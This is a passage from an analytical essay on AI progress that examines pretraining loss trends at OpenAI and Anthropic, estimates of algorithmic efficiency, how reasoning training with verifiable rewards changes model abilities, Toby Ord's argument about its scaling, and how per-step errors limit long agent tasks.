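| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 |
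| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the released models barely improved on this measure for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) places GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4 and says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, more than a year after critics had dismissed GPT-4.5.

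Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series, joined at the date that best matches the points, February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. They left out an unreleased internal model, which has an even lower loss.

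The figure of 0.022 a year averages two rather different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, slightly more than that rate would give between 2022 and early 2026. After GPT-4, the loss of released models was closer to flat than to slowly declining, so the 2024 reports of a plateau reflected a real slowdown at OpenAI.

But the losses in this chart could have stalled without OpenAI repeatedly trying larger runs and failing. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, as one would expect if the company had given the same or a very similar base model different further training. GPT-4o was also much cheaper to run than GPT-4. Matching an expensive model with a cheaper one is progress in efficiency, but it appears as a flat line when loss is plotted against release date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead, which would show the returns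 to scale.

GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to a test, since it did use far more compute than GPT-4. The extra compute lowered the loss by about 0.034. Whether that is as much as the scaling law predicted depends on the irreducible loss, which Pachocki lists among the unknowns. With Karpathy's figure of a tenfold increase in compute and an exponent of 0.05, the reducible part of the loss should fall by 11%. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.6, the reducible part of GPT-4's loss was 0.31, and the law predicts a fall of 0.034, which matches the result. If the irreducible loss is 0.4, the law predicts a fall of about 0.055, and GPT-4.5 fell short. The exponent comes from a 2020 paper on web text and may be wrong for this code.

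### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest possibility is that the change comes from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written several essays on scaling, is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that there is little held-out data.

One source of error is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and the new one cuts it into 240. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the passage is 227.5. At 0.904 per token, GPT-4o's total is 217, which is nearly 5% lower even though the per-token losses are almost the same. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, its chart understates the progress between those two models. Correcting for it would make the flat stretch less flat, but would not explain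 a sudden fall two years later.

The choice of training data is a more serious concern for 2026. oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the evaluation format. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if its predictions of prose don't improve. Later models would also predict the held-out code better if AI models had written part of it, because they train on a lot of AI-written code. Measuring the loss on several kinds of text would help to rule this out.

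If the fall is real, OpenAI may simply have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the website LessWrong, calls this the null hypothesis and argues that METR was wrong to leave it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's break falls at almost the same time. The base model of GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more run. It could have solved its problems with pretraining, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and used the much larger computers that had become available. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely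 what happened.

This account fits OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as bringing together "years of research and big bets across pre-training" and other areas. The mechanism is also well understood. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes it in a discussion of limits on AI development. If a company cannot train better base models but continues its research, unused methods pile up. Once the obstacle is gone, the company can progress very quickly until it is back near its original trend.

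By a rough calculation, the backlog could have been large enough. With the same exponent of 0.05 and an irreducible loss of 0.4, lowering the total loss from 0.90 to 0.76 means cutting the reducible loss from 0.50 to 0.36, which takes about 700 times as much compute with the old methods. If methods improved threefold a year for two years, OpenAI needed only a ninth of that, or about 80 times as much compute. By Nesov's estimate, the computing power of a leading training system grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026. But with an irreducible loss of 0.6, the same fall would take almost 300,000 times as much compute, far more than any backlog could supply. So the explanation works only if the irreducible loss is fairly low, and in that case GPT-4.5 did fall short of the scaling law in 2025, as the critics thought.

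Another explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. But the backlog explanation requires only ordinary human research, so it is hard to infer from the 2026 figures alone that AI was already responsible.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-3.5 at 0.99 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate should drop from 0.156 a year back towards roughly 0.06 once the backlog is used up. If AI is speeding up the research, the rate should hold or rise. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper end of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, in less than five months. OpenAI's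 next few base models will therefore provide a good deal of evidence about which explanation is right.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's loss curve provides evidence on whether the change was peculiar to OpenAI. Kaplan published it on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. The curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the models before it and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's index of general capability.

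Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared, not the levels. Both curves fall over time, with some flat stretches. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had almost the same loss even though each was more capable than the last. Anthropic's loss fell sharply in November, nine months after the break in OpenAI's series, but that fall comes from a single model and can't establish a new slope. Still, both companies reported large improvements in pretraining in the same year, and a stall at OpenAI can explain only OpenAI's.

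Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them used far less, and both men said that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training compute.

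Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times as much. If their compute had grown at the industry's long-run rate of four to five times a year, they would have used several hundred times as much as GPT-4. They also used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025 and is the largest run on Epoch AI's list. This is the clearest evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without the largest training run.

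It doesn't show that Anthropic could have done this cheaply. Its spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. Much of that goes to serving customers, but some pays for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic seems to have found that its compute was worth more in experiments, or in serving customers, than in one enormous training run.

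### How researchers measure better methods

To say that methods contributed more than compute, one has to put both on the same scale. Researchers do this by asking how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new result:

efficiency gain = compute the old methods would need ÷ compute the new methods used

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Before the second run, it trains a series of smaller models with the 2025 methods and fits a scaling curve to their performance. Extending the curve shows that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Davidson guesses that this is how companies calculate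 the tenfold yearly efficiency gains that people in the field talk about.

Published estimates of how fast training costs fall, leaving aside cheaper chips, range from a factor of about 3 to 60 a year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost $33 million in a year's time at the low estimate and less than $2 million at the high one. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measure different things.

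The figure of 3 comes from work on pretraining alone. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI fitted scaling laws to more than a decade of language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. This estimate leaves out reasoning training and other post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes those later stages because it measures general capability instead of loss, and it estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

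The figure of 60 is the upper end of an estimate that Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, posted on LessWrong in 2025. He measured catch-up, which compares the compute a leading model took to reach a level of capability with the least compute a later model took to reach the same level. Unlike the first developer, the later one knows the level is attainable, and it can train a small model on answers written by a large one, which is called distillation. The calculation omits the compute that went into the large model. Catch-up estimates are useful for forecasting how quickly a new ability will become cheap, but they overstate how quickly methods improve for the company in the lead.

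Experiments that hold almost everything fixed give the lowest estimates in the range. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them, with up to 10^19 FLOP each. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient as in 2019, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent. If they multiply, the total is a factor of 44 in six years, or just under 2 a year.

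Outside researchers have to estimate how much compute closed models used. If they believe a model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP when it used 10^26, they will underestimate the efficiency of its developer's methods by a factor of five. The errors cancel out if they overestimated the compute of the earlier model in the comparison by the same factor. But if compute estimates have become less accurate since companies stopped publishing the figures, Kaplan's disclosure implies that recent outside estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too low.

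The share of growth in effective compute that comes from better methods depends on which estimate of efficiency gains is used. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year. Multiplying that by the yearly efficiency gain gives the growth in effective compute. Measured in logarithms, because the two factors multiply, methods account for the following shares of that growth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share due to methods |
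| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 12× | 44% |
| 6× | 24× | 56% |
| 10× | 40× | 62% |
| 60× | 240× | 75% |

Methods contribute more than compute if they improve by more than a factor of four a year, and serious estimates fall on both sides of that rate. For a company like Anthropic, whose training runs have grown more slowly, the share due to methods is higher than the table shows.

### Whether better methods depend on scale

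The benefit of some methods depends on the size of the training run, but that calculation assumes a better method helps equally at every size. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

In terms of the scaling law, such a method changes the exponent as well as the constant. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger, and suppose the two methods do equally well at some amount of compute C₀. To match the new method at a larger amount C, the old one needs k times as much compute, where

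k = (C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the power is 0.2. At 100,000 times C₀, the new method is ten times as efficient as the old one. At C₀ it has no advantage, so a laboratory limited to small runs would see no reason to adopt it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed. Together with innovations they assessed from other papers, these accounted for less than a factor of 100. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. People had counted all of that advantage as progress in methods, but most of it would not have appeared without a huge increase in compute.

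Patel and Han make a related point about their own result. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. As networks and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable and machines run out of memory or communication capacity, and much of the research went into removing these obstacles. An experiment with small models cannot detect that benefit, because small models don't have those problems. Such an experiment may also overstate the benefit of better data. A small model has little capacity and must learn from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can take in a lot of mediocre text without much harm, so the 12-fold gain from data may shrink at the scale that leading laboratories use.

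This inflates estimates more when compute grows more between measurements. Davidson proposes correcting for it by training a model with 2026 methods but only 2025 compute, then working out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In the example, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match what the 2026 methods achieve with 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times rather than 3.3. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold. A company that compares its methods every few months will overstate its progress only slightly. Estimates that span a decade, during which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, can be wrong by far more.

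Researchers also need compute to find new methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast. Finding better training data may take less of it. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things an automated researcher could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Those experiments would still use compute, but they could be small. Progress on data could run out, though, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can extend that stock.

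### Has scale stopped paying?

The claim that returns to raw resources have fallen can mean that scaling no longer brings useful gains, or that methods now contribute more than scale. The evidence for the second reading is much stronger.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model, and the company took more than a year to match it in a regular release. Many people nevertheless saw it as evidence that larger training runs no longer brought much improvement. Its loss may have been higher than the scaling law predicted, but that depends on assumptions about the irreducible loss that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The loss of OpenAI's models then fell quickly in 2026, most plausibly in part because of a large increase in compute. The returns on pretraining were disappointing in 2024 and 2025 compared with those on reasoning training, which was new and cheap.

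Methods probably now contribute more than scale at Anthropic, judging by what Kaplan has said and how little compute its 2026 models used. The same is more likely than not for the industry as a whole, because estimates of the gains from methods start at around sixfold a year when they include the later stages of training. But methods' share can grow because they have improved faster, even if each extra unit of compute helps as much as it ever did. Some of the gains that the estimates credit to methods would also disappear if compute stopped growing, because certain methods only help in large runs and the experiments used to develop methods need compute.

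So the first statement of the claim is false if it means that returns have fallen below what the scaling laws always implied. The weaker claim that the largest training run was no longer the surest way to the best model in 2025 and 2026 still holds. Better evidence would come from models trained at 2026 scale with identical methods but different amounts of compute. Laboratories need such comparisons to plan their training runs, and Davidson has asked them to publish data that would let outsiders separate the contribution of compute from that of methods.

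## What reasoning training adds

A developer can keep nearly the same base model and still make the finished product much more capable. Kaplan illustrated this in December 2026 by comparing the AECI scores of models with nearly equal pretraining losses. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage lists the scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
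| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o, although its loss is only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points more. So better pretraining also helped, but less than half as much. Using its own very similar index, Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but o3 came out in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o in May 2024.

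Not all of the 22 points came from reasoning training. Developers do other things after pretraining, such as training on examples of good answers, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained three points before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models also write much longer chains of thought, so their scores include the benefit of extra inference compute. Kaplan also had a reason to choose striking cases, because according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he was arguing that a limit on pretraining loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's series similarly on Don't Worry About the Vase, where he writes that apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

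### How the training works

Researchers call the basic method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, usually 8 or 16. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program called a verifier grades each solution. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. A correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.
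3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.
5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

In GRPO, a widely used version, step 3 subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Rare successes therefore have a strong effect on the model. But if all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

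When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

Reasoning training works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time. The chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 83% for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, 8% for one that it solves 1% of the time, and 0.08% for one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

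On the problem with a 20% success rate, a model given ten attempts already finds at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If training raises the success rate to 80%, that probability rises to almost 100%, a gain of 11 points, compared with 60 points for pass@1. With fifty attempts, the old model already succeeds 99.999% of the time. But the chance that ten attempts in a row all succeed rises from one in ten million to 11%. Most of the improvement is therefore in reliability, which matters a great deal for the refund agent and much less for a mathematician with a proof checker.

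### Whether it creates new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reasoning training works as in this example, by bringing out abilities that the base model already had. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reasoning training, giving both up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with images.

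A model with hundreds of attempts might get the right answer by luck. To check, the researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so guessing can't explain much of the result.

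Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its much stronger R1. It beat its base model at every number of attempts. Giving a model new material to learn from can therefore raise pass@k at large k, which ordinary reasoning training did not do. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on what such training can achieve, but left open whether much larger training runs could exceed it.

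Coverage, the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts, surprisingly falls when training rewards only correct answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On a hypothetical benchmark, the base model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its success rate is 11% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and nearly 100% with 256 attempts (pass@256). Training teaches the model to prefer one approach, which solves problems in the first half 80% of the time but never works on the second half. Pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

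One reply was that the training runs had been too short. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training, which they called ProRL, increased the range of problems a model could solve. The gains were largest where the base model had solved few problems. Two studies from 2026 help explain how both results can be right.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that pass@256 is a peculiar way to judge this kind of training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one part in 10¹⁵ short of 100%. Further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and make it fail on other problems. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model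 on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The same model learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed 256 times. These gains came early, but they don't show in the total because the model lost a larger number of other problems. Chen and colleagues then changed the method to concentrate on problems the model never or almost never solved in eight attempts. Their version gives wrong solutions a negative score even when all eight are wrong, so it can push the model away from approaches that fail. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 16 within 256 attempts, compared with 14 after training with ordinary GRPO and 19 after training with the new method. The test is small, but it shows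 that the decline Yue and colleagues found depends on how researchers choose the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can raise or lower coverage in the same model, depending on the task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, using about 1.6 million sampled solutions. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

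They also compared the model's approaches to 240 questions, using 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that none of the base model's 16 had used. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is faster.

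But sixteen solutions are too few to show that an approach is new. If the base model uses an approach 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 solutions will contain it. Failing 256 times is better evidence but is also inconclusive, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 60% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can gain coverage by using its existing strategies in different proportions. For example, if training raises a strategy's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 rises from 10% to almost 100% without any new strategy.

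Researchers who study the models' internals also disagree about what reasoning training adds. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper describes them as new, but training only strengthened most of the features it affected.

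The best recent evidence for a limit to reasoning training comes from *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), which tested models on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. Reasoning training made a 9-billion-parameter model about as good at these problems as DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it rarely helped with a type of problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training changed that. This is expected from the formula for mixed groups, because ordinary training has nothing to reinforce when a model never succeeds.

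### How reliable steps become a new ability

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a gain in reliability on short tasks can be a gain in ability on long ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier" in problems where every step has to be right, because the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but anyone who tested it on 50-step problems before and after would say it had gained an ability.

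Training on single steps may not be enough to teach long chains of them, though. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on single operations on data structures got better at those operations but only slightly better at long chains of them. Models trained on the chains improved at both. In a long chain, the model has to keep track of every intermediate result, and one early mistake can make every later step wrong.

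*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could then solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions with new structures, though some deeply nested structures stayed difficult. This is evidence that models can recombine learned skills, which is an easier test than solving entirely new types of problem.

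On the evidence so far, reasoning training mostly makes a model succeed often at tasks it previously managed only occasionally, and it can extend what the model can do where the base model was close to succeeding. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the current consensus is much the same. But most of the detailed experiments used models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and short training runs. The leading laboratories train larger models on far more problems and don't publish comparable tests. Their results in mathematics can't settle the dispute either, because the OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics also had a much better base model than its predecessors.

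### Ord's argument that it scales poorly

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that more compute would add very little to the improvement from reasoning training. He started from two charts OpenAI published with o1, which plotted accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in compute for reasoning training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o3 showed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

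On these figures, a tenfold increase in reasoning training helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long. Ord combined this with estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, helps as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. Matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reasoning training, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does.

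Ord thought the reason was that the model learns little from each solution. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reasoning training, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right. Ord estimated that reasoning training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Increasing reasoning training at first added little to the total compute used for training, because reasoning training started so small. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reasoning training uses 1. Ten times as much reasoning training raises the total from 101 to 110, or by about 9%. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord believed that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in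 July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind.

Ord also claimed that an early reasoning model got most of its advantage over its base model from using chains of thought about 30 times as long. When he compared the two at the same answer length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. A company pays for training once but for long answers every time somebody uses the model. Ord concluded that inference was the main form of scaling left, and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

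### What later results say about it

Later studies support Ord on the shape of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to performance:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway between them, and B sets how steep the curve is. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and B = 1, the model scores 50% at C_mid, 74.5% at ten times that compute and 79.4% at a hundred times. Any further compute adds less than one point in total. A score that can't exceed 100% has to level off, so a ceiling on one benchmark doesn't mean the model has stopped improving in general.

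The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and Meta reported such a line in 2026 for the training scores of its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The straight line predicted the later scores better when they trained on mathematics alone, but when they added programming problems, performance levelled off and the S-curve did better. Predictions were good for mathematics but much less dependable for programming and planning.

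Ord's estimate of the slope is less certain than his claim about the curve's shape. The estimate comes mainly from one company's charts of one benchmark, and it describes the training methods of 2024 and early 2025. Those methods seem to have left a lot of room for improvement. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of training spent on problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so a measurement of the return on compute late in that run would have reflected mostly wasted training. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms and found that, with every one, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below what their base models could reach in 256 attempts.

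The Claude models of 2026 also suggest that reasoning models can improve without a huge increase in training compute. Ord says about half of Grok 4's training compute went into reasoning training, which would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure covers all stages of training, Anthropic got better results with less than half the compute that Grok 4 used for reasoning training alone. Ord may well be right that nobody can afford another millionfold increase, but better methods and better base models have made it less necessary.

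It is also hard to divide the credit between training and longer thinking, because each makes the other more useful. A model without reasoning training would gain much less from 30 times as many tokens, since it tends to wander or repeat its mistakes, and a trained model that has to answer at once can't use much of what it has learned. Ord was right that long answers make these models more expensive to run, but that doesn't make training a minor part of the improvement, because the model needs it to make good use of the extra tokens.

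The argument's assumption about pretraining turned out to be its weakest part. Ord wrote when pretraining appeared to have stalled, before the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain describe. Ord suspects that this fall is a measurement artefact. If it isn't, developers can still turn compute and better methods into stronger base models.

Overall progress did not slow as cheap reasoning training ran out. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, adds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale reasoning training. If so, Anthropic sped up around when Ord expected the easy gains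 to end. Other changes, such as AI agents helping with research, could explain the faster improvement, so the timing is only weak evidence against him.

### A new form of scaling

Developers have scaled up reasoning training since it was introduced. Ord estimates that o3 used about ten times as much of it as o1. The two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, and o3 scores 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because o3 also benefited from better methods and GPT-4o is not the same model as GPT-4. But it fits Ord's view that a tenfold increase in reasoning training improves a model less than a tenfold increase in pretraining. The difference in cost explains why OpenAI preferred reasoning training at the time. If reasoning training was still as small as Ord believed,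 increasing it tenfold added about a tenth to the cost of training, while increasing pretraining tenfold multiplied the cost by ten.

Unlike the older kind of scaling, reasoning training needs a supply of problems with checkable answers, and it is uncertain how far the gains carry over to work that can't be graded automatically. The returns also depend on the base model. If better pretraining raises a model's success rate on a hard problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a group of eight attempts becomes about a hundred times as likely to include a success the model can learn from. The base models that improved in 2026 should therefore have made reasoning training more productive, so the two kinds of scaling are better understood as complements than as successive eras.

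Developers can predict, within limits, how much a model will improve when they put more compute into reasoning training. That makes it a form of scaling, although Sutskever was reluctant to call it that. Much of the improvement is a higher chance of success on the first attempt. This gain in reliability comes from adding compute, so it isn't evidence that progress has shifted away from scale.

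## Whether models succeed every time

Reasoning training mostly raises the chance that a model succeeds on its first attempt. An agent on a long task has to succeed at many steps in a row, so even a small error rate per step can keep it from finishing.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

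n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can finish. If its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on a test of single steps rises by one point, but the length of task it can finish half the time goes from 34 steps to 69. Scores on short questions can therefore seem to stall while agents become much better at long tasks.

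If an agent is equally likely to fail at every step, the task length it finishes 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length it finishes half the time, whatever its error rate. For 99% success the fraction is about one seventieth. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons, which measure tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, its 50% horizon is like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

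### Whether the error rate stays constant

In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the formula on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it receives some words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Small models handled single turns almost perfectly, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, as the formula predicts.

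But accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, which explains part of the decline. Larger models had the same weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

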